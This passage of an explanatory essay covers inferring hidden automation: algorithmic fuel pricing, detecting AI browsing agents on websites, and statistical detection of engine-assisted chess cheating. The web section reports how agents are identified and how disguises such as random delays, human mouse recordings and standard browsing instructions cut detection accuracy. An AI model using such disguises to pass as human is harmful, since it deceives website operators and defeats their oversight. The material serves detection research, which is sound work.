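The first two breaks are three weeks apart, so the station is an adopter. The draft dates adoption by averaging the breaks, which here gives late June 2017. If the second break had come on 17 July, five weeks after the first, the station would have counted as a non-adopter.

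By this rule, about 20% of the real stations were adopters. Clark and Ershov report that most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

The four-week limit is less strict than it sounds, because four markers form six pairs and any of them could meet it by coincidence. Suppose that each marker had a significant break in a random week out of 150, all for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least two breaks would fall within four weeks of each other is about 31%. If only two markers had a significant break, it would be about 6%. Coincidence could account for a good part of the 20%.

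The clustering of the dates is better evidence. Coincidental dates would be spread evenly over the three years, with about a sixth in any six months. In the draft, more than half of the adoption dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017. The rest may belong to early adopters, late adopters or stations that adopted nothing, and the test cannot separate these groups.

The markers are also not independent. A station that changes its price more often will, on average, make its next change sooner after a competitor's, even if it ignores the competitor. If the changes came at random moments, going from six a day to nine would shorten this wait by a third. More frequent price changes alone could therefore cause a break in two markers in the same week. The oil and weather markers are better in this respect, because a station can change its price more often without responding to the weather.

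### Margins, and the problem of who adopts

Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't. A good manager might both install it and earn higher margins for other reasons, or a station might buy it because its margins are falling. The draft starts from this equation:

y_it = α_i + α_t + β D_it + γ X_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the margin of station *i* in month *t*. α_i covers lasting differences between stations, and α_t covers whatever affected all stations that month. D_it is 1 once the station has adopted the software and 0 before. X_it covers changing local conditions, such as the number of competitors, and ε_it covers everything else. β is the effect of adoption, but the estimate will be biased if D_it is correlated with ε_it, as it would be if managers bought the software when they expected a good year.

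The economists solved this by using decisions made at the brand's headquarters. Headquarters may help with training and costs, which makes a station more likely to adopt, but it is unlikely to choose software for the whole country because of one station's circumstances. Outsiders can't see these decisions either, so the economists used a proxy, the share of the brand's other stations that the test had already classified as adopters. They then estimated β using only the part of adoption that this share predicts.

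By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%. With the draft's three markers, the estimate was 9%, even though about a fifth of the stations were classified as adopters in both cases. The estimated effect evidently depends on which markers the observer chooses.

The increase came only at stations with competition. The draft treats a station as a monopoly if it is the only one in its postcode, and monopolies that adopted the software had no measurable gain. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station adopted. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30% in its notice for a later talk by Ershov. Where every station had adopted, they also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a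 price rise. A station has little reason to cut its price if a competitor will match the cut before it brings in many customers.

These results give the classification some support. The rule for finding adopters does not use margins, and if it had picked stations at random, there would be no reason for margins to depend on whether the neighbours were picked too. But if a brand's head office told its stations to watch their competitors more closely and stop undercutting them, their markers would break together, and their margins and the brand's share of "adopters" would rise without any new software. As a check, the economists replaced each station's brand with a random one and found no effect, which makes a nationwide trend an unlikely explanation but does not rule out a change of policy within a brand.

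### Other explanations for a break

The stock-market studies could check their methods against labelled data, but the economists had no records from the stations to confirm or correct their dates, so the false positive rate is unknown. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of stations' pricing software to learn whether competitors buy the same program. The census would also supply the missing labels.

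A new owner who checks competitors' prices every hour would start changing the station's price more often and responding faster in the week of the takeover. Changes of owner would not bunch together in the summer of 2017, so they can explain isolated cases but not the cluster. A lender watching a single rival has no cluster to compare it with, so it might be unable to tell a new head of lending from new software.

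A break at one station could also cause a break at another. If a station installs software and starts changing its price more often, a neighbour who follows by hand will change more often too. The economists looked for this in markets with two stations and found many in which only one counted as an adopter, so one station's adoption did not always make its neighbour look like an adopter too.

The method keeps only one break per marker, which is a sensible precaution because different tests can find very different numbers of breaks in the same data. *Structural Change in (Economic) Time Series* (2017) applied several tests to oil prices. One found nine breaks, and another, with its recommended settings, found 35. But if a station's prices changed more sharply when a competitor closed in 2016 than when the station installed software in 2017, the method would choose the wrong year. The economists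 found that the F-statistics generally had a single peak, which suggests that a second plausible break date was uncommon.

It is also unclear how well a break measures automation. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as identifying changes in pricing technology, which is more exact than calling it a measure of automation. In 2015 Shell promised customers with its loyalty card that each of its stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest within 30 minutes. A fixed rule like that leaves a person little to decide. A station that replaced fixed rules with a program that learns could therefore show a clear break without becoming more automated.

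The opposite error, missing a station that did adopt the software, is more serious for anyone monitoring an agreement. A station that adopted before January 2016 would show no break, and the draft acknowledges that it would count such stations as non-adopters. Every later test would likewise miss a lender that automated before its rival began keeping records.

An adoption date is also weak evidence of how much people are involved in pricing afterwards. One supplier states that 80 to 90% of station owners leave its program's default settings alone. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found that people in a laboratory pricing game repeatedly overrode the algorithm they had adopted. Stations where people override the software are mixed operations, but the classification has only two categories and groups them with the fully automated stations.

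An older method looks for decision regularity rather than a break, so it can identify a seller that was automated from the first day. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) looked for automated sellers on Amazon by measuring how closely each seller's price followed a target, such as the lowest price for the same product. If a seller is always five cents below the cheapest competitor, however often that competitor changes its price, it is probably using a simple program. But the observer has to guess the target, and a program that uses sales, weather and costs may not follow any single price closely enough to be noticed.

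### The price rule of April 2026

A new German law has since disrupted the markers. Since 1 April 2026, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket* (2026), the text in the official gazette, has allowed filling stations to raise prices only once per calendar day, at noon. Stations may still cut prices as often as they like, which is meant to preserve competition, according to a committee report of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The law followed a sharp rise in oil prices caused by war in the Middle East. The report also mentions the competition authority's concern about how often stations changed their prices.

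By 2026, stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day, according to Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*. In the earlier data, a typical break was a rise from six changes a day to nine. An observer who took nine changes a day as a sign of software would have concluded by 2026 that almost every station used it. Comparing each station with its own past avoids that mistake, but it works badly when a law changes every station's behaviour on the same day.

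Jung and colleagues found that prices used to rise and fall in seven or eight cycles a day, and that the law reduced these to one. Each marker is affected differently:

- **Price changes per day.** A station can no longer raise its price several times a day, so it has fewer chances to cut it again. Only the number of cuts still reflects the station's own choice.
- **Response to a competitor.** A station can still match a cut at once. It cannot answer a rise until the next noon, and at noon everyone may raise prices together, so it is impossible to tell who is responding to whom.
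- **Response to oil and weather.** Good news about costs can reach the pump within minutes, while bad news may have to wait almost a day. Daily averages should still show some response, but a test that used the hour of each change would mistake the legal delay for a slow station.

A test that covered April 2026 would probably find two or more breaks at a typical station within four weeks, and would classify it as a new adopter even if the same person still set its prices. Researchers could start a new record after the law took effect, or compare each station with the average of all the others in the same week. Neither method would identify a station that had already automated. Regular timing would not identify one either, because the law now requires price increases to happen at exactly noon.

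The law would also complicate a repeat of the margin study. Jung and colleagues estimate that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre when the law took effect, with no significant change for diesel. It applied to every station at once, so they had no unaffected stations for comparison.

Compliance with the noon rule is much easier to check than the use of software. The law restricts when a price may rise, whoever or whatever sets it, so checking compliance requires only the price and the time. If the price reports suggest that a station has broken the rule, the federal office must send the case and the data to the responsible state authority, which can impose a fine of up to €100,000.

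## Websites: telling people, scripts and AI agents apart

Website operators constantly have to tell people from software, because bots (programs that visit websites) copy articles, buy up tickets and try out stolen passwords. Operators can record far more of a visitor's behaviour than a driver can see of a filling station's. Bots make about half of all requests for web pages, according to figures from the internet security company Cloudflare cited in *Shy Guys* (Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues, 2026).

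With a base rate that high, even a modest test is useful. Van Boxem and colleagues propose one that catches 67.7% of bot traffic with a false positive rate of 3%, a likelihood ratio of about 23. If half of all requests come from bots, about 96% of the requests it flags are from bots. If only 1% of requests came from bots, the figure would be about 19%. The test relies mainly on how a visitor's browser describes itself. A bot can fake that description, so companies that sell bot detection also look at behaviour.

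### What a website can record

A website can send a small program with each page that runs in the visitor's browser and records the time of every key press, mouse movement and scroll. *Introducing Precursor*, by Elmore and Wolters, describes Cloudflare's version. A person's mouse tends to move in an arc because the wrist pivots, and it trembles, overshoots and changes speed on the way. Simple bots move it in a straight line or along a perfect mathematical curve. The program also compares signals with each other, such as by checking that typing happens only while the cursor is in a text box. It follows each visitor for a whole session because modern bots can look human for short periods. Cloudflare sells this product, and the announcement gives no error rates.

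Researchers who run online surveys now need similar evidence. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood tested an AI survey respondent that passed nearly all the attention checks it was given, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends recording typing rhythm, mouse paths and switches to other windows, on the grounds that current agents cannot easily fake these consistently. It adds that newer models already vary their mouse movements.

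A firm watching a rival rarely gets data this rich. A lender can record how applicants use its own website, but it can't record how a rival's loan officers work. It may still be able to see when the rival issues each decision, and so measure the time between decisions.

### Measuring how regular the gaps are

Here are two invented visitors to a website. Each requests nine pages, which leaves eight gaps.

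| | Gaps in seconds | Average | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 | 10 | 0.07 | 0 bits |
| Person | 3, 41, 8, 2, 15, 6, 1, 4 | 10 | 12.4 | 2.25 bits |

The averages are identical, but the standard deviation is about 175 times larger for the person. (The *variance*, which some detectors use instead, is the standard deviation squared.)

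*Entropy* measures how hard it is to predict which range a gap will fall into. To calculate it here, sort the gaps into six ranges: under 2 seconds, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16, 16 to 32, and 32 or more, with a gap on a boundary going into the higher range. If pᵢ is the share of gaps in range *i*, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

All of the script's gaps fall between 8 and 16 seconds, so there is nothing to predict and H is 0. The person has a quarter of the gaps in each of three ranges and an eighth in each of two others:

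H = 3 × (1/4 × 2) + 2 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.25

This is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find which range a gap falls in. The result depends on the ranges. With ranges a tenth of a second wide, the script would score 1.5 bits and the person 3.

Entropy can catch scripts that the standard deviation misses. A script that alternates between gaps of 1 and 19 seconds has a standard deviation of 9, which is not far from the person's, but an entropy of only 1 bit. A script that kept repeating the person's eight gaps in the same order would still have an entropy of 2.25 bits. The observer can catch it by calculating *conditional entropy*, which measures how hard the next gap is to predict from those before it and is zero for this script.

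Low entropy is good evidence of automation, but a script that waits for random lengths of time can have entropy as high as a person's. High entropy is therefore poor evidence of a person, as is a slow reaction.

Around 2010, Zi Chu and colleagues used the entropy of the gaps between an account's tweets, along with other signs such as content, to sort Twitter accounts into humans, bots and "cyborgs", which combined the two. Many social scientists later used ready-made classifiers to count bots in political debates. In 2020 Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested a popular one, Botometer, on accounts they had already verified as human or automated. They warned that studies relying on it would mistake many people for bots and vice versa. Most of the studies had not checked the classifier against labelled accounts, although such accounts had been available all along.

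### Why AI agents look different from scripts

In an AI browsing agent, a language model reads a web page, decides what to do next and sends commands to a browser. A traditional script runs through fixed steps without needing to stop, but an agent pauses while the model works out the next step, then acts immediately and directly. Akamai, another company that sells bot detection, reports that agents often leave gaps of two to three seconds between mouse actions. People's mouse movements wander and backtrack more.

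But some people browse as directly as agents do. When Akamai trained a model to recognise agents from short sequences of mouse events, the people it wrongly flagged tended to be those who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Anyone inferring a rival's automation from its efficiency could make the same mistake, because a loan officer who handles a simple file without hesitation also shows few signs of being human.

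Detectors trained only on people and scripts can mistake AI agents for people. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors on recordings of people and on simulated scripts, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude operated a browser. Three of the detectors classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human, while the fourth made no such errors. When they added labelled agent sessions to the training data as a third category, all three types of detector they tested recognised every agent session.

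They needed only two measures to catch every agent: the number of mouse movements the browser registered per second and the variation in click length. Both depend on the automation software that passes the model's commands to the browser. That software doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. The four measures they had designed to capture pauses, which they expected to reveal the agents, were unnecessary, as was the entropy of the gaps.

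The people in this study solved visual puzzles with a mouse, while the agents filled in forms and read articles, so the detectors might have learned to tell the tasks apart. The researchers repeated the test using only measures that both kinds of task produce, and the detectors still caught every agent. The simulated scripts are a weaker part of the study because labelled recordings of real bots are hard to get. The researchers instead assumed how bots behave, including an average entropy of 1.0 for simple scripts, compared with 3.5 for people.

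These detectors recognise whatever carried out the clicks. An agent would leave much the same traces whether a person dictated every click or gave it one instruction and left it unattended. The lenders' agreement allows only the first of these arrangements.

### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) made the fullest comparison of agents with people in *FP-Agent*. They built a website and gave every visitor a private copy at a random address, so they knew who or what was behind each session. They tested seven agents: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern.

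Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among three tasks: booking a flight, putting keyboards in a shopping basket, and summarising a forum discussion in a reply. For comparison, 56 undergraduates at one university did the same tasks on their own computers, for a total of 546 sessions.

The researchers turned each session into 50 behavioural features, such as the average time a key stayed down, and 418 features of the browser, such as its screen size and fonts. Typing separated the groups very clearly. The table gives average times in milliseconds for the students and the four agents that typed one key at a time.

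| | Gap between keys | Time each key stayed down |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 120.4 | 97.5 |
| Skyvern | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Browser Use | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude for Chrome | 0.6 | 0.9 |

At Claude's speed, typing a 500-character reply would take less than a second. The gaps between keystrokes were also far more regular for the agents, with a standard deviation below one millisecond for each of the four, compared with 79 milliseconds for the students. Claude typed like this only when the instructions asked it to, and otherwise filled in the whole box at once. The other three agents pasted their text.

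The agents' mouse pointers jumped to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved across the screen to it. Agents also tended to scroll in sudden jumps. Both groups shared some behaviour that seems human. Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students did, though not to correct slips. Manus cleared each box before typing, and Skyvern repeatedly typed an entry, deleted all of it and typed something equivalent.

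Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest, using eight classes, one for each of the seven agents and one for people. They report the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall. For the class "Manus", *precision* is the share of sessions labelled Manus that came from Manus, and *recall* is the share of Manus's sessions that the classifier labels correctly.

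F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 score of 0.64, below the plain average of 0.70, because F1 is lower when precision and recall are far apart. The table also gives the results of training the classifier on two of the tasks and testing it on the third.

| Features | F1, familiar tasks | F1, unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | not tested |
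| Behaviour only | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Much of the near-perfect result for behaviour therefore depended on the same task being in the training data. It is hard to tell from the lower scores how reliably a person can be distinguished from an agent, because confusing Comet with Atlas lowers F1 as much as confusing Comet with a student.

Even a perfect score leaves the false positive rate uncertain. A fifth of the 546 human sessions is about 109. If the true false positive rate were 2.7%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 109 independent sessions. At that rate, an inspector who caught all 10 cheats among 1,000 lenders would also flag about 27 honest lenders. But the sessions were not independent, because each student contributed several. The paper does not mention keeping each student's sessions together when dividing the data, so the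 classifier may have been trained and tested on the same people.

The students are also an unusually uniform group. The most informative feature in the combined classifier was whether the visitor pasted anything, which people with password managers often do. Someone who uses a screen reader and no mouse would lack the pointer movements that distinguish a person. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not cover the full range of human behaviour.

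Cloudflare's widely used free bot controls, tested on the same website, fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves, so Cloudflare probably did not need to infer anything from its behaviour. The comparison is a poor guide to which method is better, because FP-Agent had trained on hundreds of sessions from each of the seven agents and Cloudflare's behavioural product is part of a separate paid service.

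### Identifying the model behind an agent

Behaviour can reveal more than the presence of an agent. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a website could tell which of 14 language models was operating the browser. All the models used the same *harness*, the software that shows a model the page and turns its decisions into clicks. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks, either answering questions from Wikipedia or choosing products on Amazon. The researchers measured 41 features of each session, including the time before the first action and the spread of clicks across the screen.

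The paper's headline F1 of 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the two sets of Wikipedia questions. *Macro F1*, which averages the scores of all 14 models with equal weight, was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks. That is far better than guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time. Macro F1 averaged 27% after ten actions and 72% after a hundred.

Timing was the most useful evidence here, but Choudhary and colleagues did not need it. The harness probably explains the difference. When all the models act through the same software, they share its quirks and differ only in how long they take and what they do.

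The same dependence makes the results fragile. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the test with six of the models and a second harness. Classifiers trained on one harness scored between 10% and 21% on the other, when guessing would give about 17%. Training on both restored the score to between 74% and 81%. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, scored below 30% across the 14 models.

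A rival's private software would be an unfamiliar model in an unfamiliar harness. To simulate part of this problem, the researchers left one model out of the training data and measured how often the classifier rated a session from that model as stranger than a session from a known one. Chance would give 50%. Most models scored above 60%, and the best result was 84%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, it scored below 50% on three of the four sets of tasks because the classifier confidently mistook it for something else.

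Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, compared six agents, 30 people and three traditional crawlers, which are scripts that copy page after page. Each agent and crawler made 30 visits. Behaviour on the page identified every agent and every person correctly. (The crawlers produced no mouse or keyboard activity to compare.)

The results for timing alone are closer to what an outsider could obtain, because they use only the times of a visitor's requests to the website. Timing identified about 86% of all visitors correctly, but F1 varied widely, from at least 0.98 for each of the crawlers to between 0.72 and 0.95 for the agents and only 0.54 for people. The crawlers kept to steady rhythms, while people varied so much that their timing overlapped with that of the agents. A method that recognises machines well can therefore be bad at confirming that a person is present,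 which an honest lender would want its rival to believe.

The perfect score for behaviour may be partly due to the design of the test. Four of the agents skipped the last page in all 30 of their visits, and the features included which pages a visitor had opened. That would help the classifier only on this website. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse as agents change, and say it will need regular updates.

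### How much disguise reduces detection

None of the agents in *FP-Agent* appeared to be trying to avoid detection, and Kang and colleagues left disguise for future work. Two other studies measured the effect of disguise and got very different results.

- **No loss.** Choudhary and colleagues tried four kinds of disguise, the strongest of which used recordings of real people's mouse movements. Their detectors missed none of the 1,274 disguised sessions. All four disguises left the automation software in place, and with it the signs that had given the agents away.
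- **A large loss, mostly reversible.** When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays, the score of their existing classifier fell sharply. In a separate test with four models, a standard set of browsing instructions reduced macro F1 from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining on examples of the changed behaviour recovered most of the loss from the delays and raised the score with the standard instructions to 0.96.

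A website can retrain its classifier quickly and cheaply. Lugoloobi and colleagues spent three days collecting sessions and $2,890 on fees to the companies that run some of the models, then refitted their classifier in about three seconds. But retraining requires labelled examples of the disguised behaviour. A website can usually get them by running a publicly available agent itself, whereas a lender cannot run its rival's private system. The scores before retraining are therefore a more realistic guide to what a lender could achieve.

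### Daily cycles

Traffic over days can show whether people are involved, even when machines make every request. In Akamai's *AI Pulse* series, Lester (2025) compared hourly traffic from AI crawlers, which collect pages in bulk to train or update models, with traffic from AI fetchers, which retrieve a page when someone asks a chatbot a question that requires it. Lester expected fetchers to slow down when their users were asleep.

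ChatGPT's fetcher had a daily cycle, with quiet periods that generally matched the local night in each region, although the Asia-Pacific region was often an exception. Perplexity's fetcher followed a similar pattern. The crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity had no daily cycle. A website that looked at single requests would have seen only software in both cases, but the fetchers' daily cycle indicates that people were prompting them.

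Anthropic's fetcher for Claude had no daily cycle, although it too is supposed to respond to users. Lester concludes that the hypothesis is not entirely correct and suspects that people drive this fetcher less directly. Alternatively, its users might be spread across time zones that the regional figures do not separate, or many of its requests might come from tasks people set up in advance. A missing cycle is therefore weak evidence that nobody is involved. Lester's article also charts the cycles without measuring their strength.

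A daily cycle shows that people are involved somewhere, but they may be the company's customers rather than its staff. If a lender's software refuses applications as soon as they arrive, its refusals will drop at night because the applicants are asleep. A lender whose officers go home at six will show a similar drop. To tell the two apart, a competitor could submit a few test applications at three in the morning. A refusal within seconds would suggest that no officer had read the file. A refusal at half past nine could come from an officer who had just arrived, or from software that holds its letters until the office opens.

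## Chess: detecting occasional help from a computer

A chess player who gets moves from a computer still moves the pieces by hand, and can wait a normal length of time before each move. Officials looking for cheating therefore study the moves themselves, which makes chess a good test of how much can be inferred from decision regularity. Chess also tests whether mixed operation can be detected, because a cheat may play nearly every move unaided.

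A *chess engine* is a program that scores the possible moves in a position and recommends the best. It gives the scores in pawns, so a move that scores 0.5 less than the best is a mistake worth half a pawn. Engines that run on a phone now play better than the world champion.

A *rating* measures a player's strength from past results. It rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. A player past the beginner stage might be rated 1500, while the best players in the world are rated about 2800. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should average about 0.76 per game.

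Unlike a suspicious lender, a chess observer therefore has a copy of the program that a player may be using and a measure of how well that player plays without it.

### Why obvious moves prove little

If a player loses a queen and can immediately take the opponent's queen in return, a beginner and an engine will both do so, so matching the engine's move has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A match is stronger evidence of computer help when several moves look reasonable and the best one is hard to find.

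Strong players also often agree with engines without any help. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, built the only detection system that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) has approved. He expects players rated 1400 to agree with the engine Stockfish 39% of the time, and players rated 2800 to agree 61% of the time (Regan 2025, *Arbiters Corner April 2025*). If a fifth of all positions have an obvious best move that everyone finds, the rates in the other positions are about 24% and 51%. An overall agreement rate of 58% would be ordinary for a top grandmaster but remarkable for a club player.

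### The screening index

The first of the two stages in Regan's system is a quick screening of every player in a tournament. It counts how often each player chose the engine's first choice and how much their moves lost on average, normally from turn 9 to turn 60, and compares the results with the averages for the player's rating. The engine runs for a similar length of time on every move. Engines change their recommendation as they calculate, so an accuser who counts a match with any move the engine recommended along the way will find too many matches.

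The result is the Raw Outlier Index. A player who exactly meets expectations gets 50, and the standard deviation is 5, the same as for the number of heads in 100 coin flips. Scores from 40 to 60 are normal. Officials may look further into a complaint if the score is above 60, and may ask for the full test if it is above 70.

High readings are inevitable in a large tournament. 4NCL's *Article on Anti-Cheating Online*, written in 2020 by an organiser for an English team league, describes a season of in-person games in which 18 of 1,097 readings were 60 or higher. (Some players appear twice because Regan uses two engines.) If the readings followed a bell curve, about 25 would be that high by chance. The league also had 26 readings below 40, which are a useful check because help from an engine would not explain them.

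In the league's online games, the middle reading was still close to 50, but several players had readings above 70. In years of in-person tournaments, the organiser had seen only one reading of 70, from a player later caught using an engine. An excess of high readings without a matching excess of low ones is good evidence that some players were cheating, even before anyone decides which ones.

A single high reading can have an explanation other than help from a computer. In another tournament, the highest reading was 67, which the organiser traced to using the player's rating for faster games as the baseline. The test measures the gap between a player's moves and their rating, so an error in the rating looks like help from a computer. A fast-improving junior can cause the same problem.

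### The full test and the z-score

The full test estimates how often a player of a given rating would match the engine in the exact positions that arose. It takes hours of computing per game. Regan (2017), in *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess*, gives the main equation. If p₁ is the probability that the player chooses the engine's first move, pᵢ is the probability of another move, and δᵢ is how much worse the engine scores that move, then

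log(p₁) / log(pᵢ) = exp(−(δᵢ / s)^c)

The probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 1. When two moves are equally good, δᵢ is 0 and the equation makes them equally likely. The number *s* is lower for players who notice small differences between moves, and *c* is higher for players who avoid large mistakes. Regan fits both to thousands of games by players of each rating, not to the games of the person under suspicion.

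Oxera's *Computer move?*, an economics consultancy's review of the system, gives *s* ≈ 0.082 and *c* ≈ 0.515 for a rating of 2700. For such a player choosing among three moves, the equation gives a 59% chance of finding the best one if the other two are each a tenth of a pawn worse, and a 99% chance if they are each three pawns worse.

The *z-score* is the gap between the observed and expected number of matches, in standard deviations. If the chance of a match in a position is *r*, that position adds *r* to the expected total and *r*(1 − *r*) to the variance. For an invented player who made 250 moves in nine games, both totals are sums over 250 positions.

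| Positions | Number | Chance of a match | Expected matches | Variance | Observed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 60 | 0.95 | 57 | 2.85 | 58 |
| Moderate | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 25.00 | 62 |
| Hard | 90 | 0.30 | 27 | 18.90 | 38 |
| Total | 250 | | 134 | 46.75 | 158 |

z = (158 − 134) / √46.75 ≈ 3.5

Almost all of the surplus comes from the moderate and hard positions, because even a perfect record in the obvious ones would have added only three matches to the expected total.

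If the moves were independent, about one honest player in 4,300 would do this well by luck. Moves within a game are slightly related, so *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) lowers the z-score by 10 to 15%. This player's adjusted score is then about 3.0 to 3.2, which one honest player in 700 to 1,300 would reach.

The real test combines three measures, including the average size of a player's mistakes. According to Regan, its most common result is that the player faced unusually clear-cut positions. It often gives a normal score to a player whose screening index was above 65.

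### Thresholds for an accusation

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which took effect that November, set these thresholds:

| Evidence | z-score | How often an honest player would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics alone, in person | 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Statistics alone, online | 4.25 | Almost 1 in 100,000 |
| Statistics in support of other evidence | 2.50 | 1 in 161 |

If FIDE brings a case against a player whose score is above the threshold for a case based on statistics alone, it presumes that the player cheated, and the player has to rebut that presumption.

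The thresholds are high because cheating in person is rare. Regan usually estimates that one player in 10,000 does it. About one honest player in 31,600 would reach a z-score of 4, so at that base rate a score of 4 gives odds of only 3 to 1 that the player cheated. At 5.00 the odds are about 350 to 1. Regan thinks about one player in 50 cheats online, so a lower threshold is enough there.

These odds assume that every cheat reaches the threshold. If only one in ten does, the odds at 5.00 fall to about 35 to 1, because the number of honest players who reach it stays the same. Oxera is therefore right that the meaning of a high score depends on how cheats behave. If most of them use the engine sparingly, a larger share of the players near the threshold will be innocent. Regan argues that sensitivity does not matter, because a test that misses most cheats will also miss most honest players who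 have a brilliant day, but that would be true only if honest players reached high scores less often than the z-score implies.

Other evidence helps because it singles out a player for a reason unrelated to the score. Very few players have a phone on them during a game, so a modest z-score for one who does is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the evidence has to be relevant to cheating. Regan gives green sneakers as an example of evidence that isn't, since they are also rare but an accuser would notice them only after seeing the score.

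Games played before strong engines were widely available are close to labelled data, because people must have chosen the moves. Oxera cites a 2015 study by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro, which analysed 120,000 games from before 2005 and found that the system would have marked at least 92 players as suspicious. Regan objects that the study seems to misunderstand his procedure, although he adopted one of its recommendations. He checks his own error rates by drawing 10,000 random sets of nine games from players at each rating level and counting how often the results fall outside the predicted range.

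### How much a few moves are worth

A cheat can avoid a high z-score by using the engine rarely. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much such a player would still gain. Two copies of Stockfish, both set to a rating of 1500, played each other, and a full-strength copy chose a few of White's moves. Each score is an average over a million games.

| Moves chosen by the stronger engine | Average score, well-chosen moments | Average score, random moments |
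|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

The figures for three and four well-chosen moves come from a simpler method of choosing moves, which scored 0.66 with one move and 0.76 with two. A player rated about 150 points above the opponent would expect to score 0.71. One well-chosen move raised the score more than five random ones, which brought it to only 0.59.

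People would gain less, because they more often waste an advantage. Keren compared the simulated games with human games at about the same rating and estimated that one assisted move would raise a person's score to about 0.63. This is a rough correction that Keren has not yet tested on human players.

One assisted move per game hardly affects the z-score. Suppose the player in the earlier example had taken one hard move in each of the nine games from an engine and otherwise played as expected. The player would have matched the engine's choice on 30% of those moves anyway, so the help adds 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 matches and raises the z-score by about 0.9. Luck alone often causes a difference of that size. The z-score would reach 5.00 only after more than 250 such games.

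Three assisted moves per game would raise the z-score by about 2.8, enough to support other evidence but far too little on its own. This fits what Regan told TIME in 2022, that he could generally catch someone who cheated three times a game over nine games. He said a player who cheated once or twice a game could gain an advantage without being noticed.

The share of decisions that a machine makes can therefore be a poor measure of how much it contributes. A lender could let software decide one application in 30, choosing those where a good decision is worth most, and leave the rest to its officers. Its degree of automation would be only about 3%, yet it might gain most of the benefit that the agreement was meant to prevent.

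Counting how many moves match the engine's also discards information about where those moves occurred. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, propose testing whether a player's accuracy improves when positions become difficult, since an unaided player usually gets worse. In simulated matches of 40 games, with 40 moves in each, the test caught every cheat who took 20 moves a game from the engine, 79% of those who took 12, 15% of those who took eight, and almost none of those who took five or fewer.

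Real cheats might be harder to catch than the simulated ones, because Turk and Polson built the simulated ones to show the pattern the test detects. In their model, the engine's help appears one move after the difficult position, but a real player who asked for help would presumably use it at once.

Turk and Polson's method also lets an observer check a rival after every game without accumulating false alarms. They keep a running score that starts at 1, and after each game they multiply it by a number that is higher for more suspicious games but averages no more than 1 for an honest player. If they flag a player only when the score reaches 100, the chance of ever flagging an honest player is at most 1%, however many games they check. This guarantee requires an accurate sample of the player's honest games. They warn that a player the test never flags may still be cheating.

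### The Niemann dispute

In September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, at a tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew and hinted that Niemann had cheated. Niemann said that he had cheated in online games when he was 12 and 16, but not since. Carlsen later wrote that Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had said. The organisers tightened security and found nothing on Niemann.

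The website Chess.com then alleged that Niemann had cheated in more than a hundred online games. He sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million, and both he and Chess.com cited Regan in support.

Regan had found Niemann's recent in-person play normal for his rating, and was dismayed that Carlsen had accused Niemann without apparent statistical evidence. But Regan did not claim to have cleared Niemann. He largely endorsed Chess.com's report on the online games, and complained that the lawsuit overstated what he had said.

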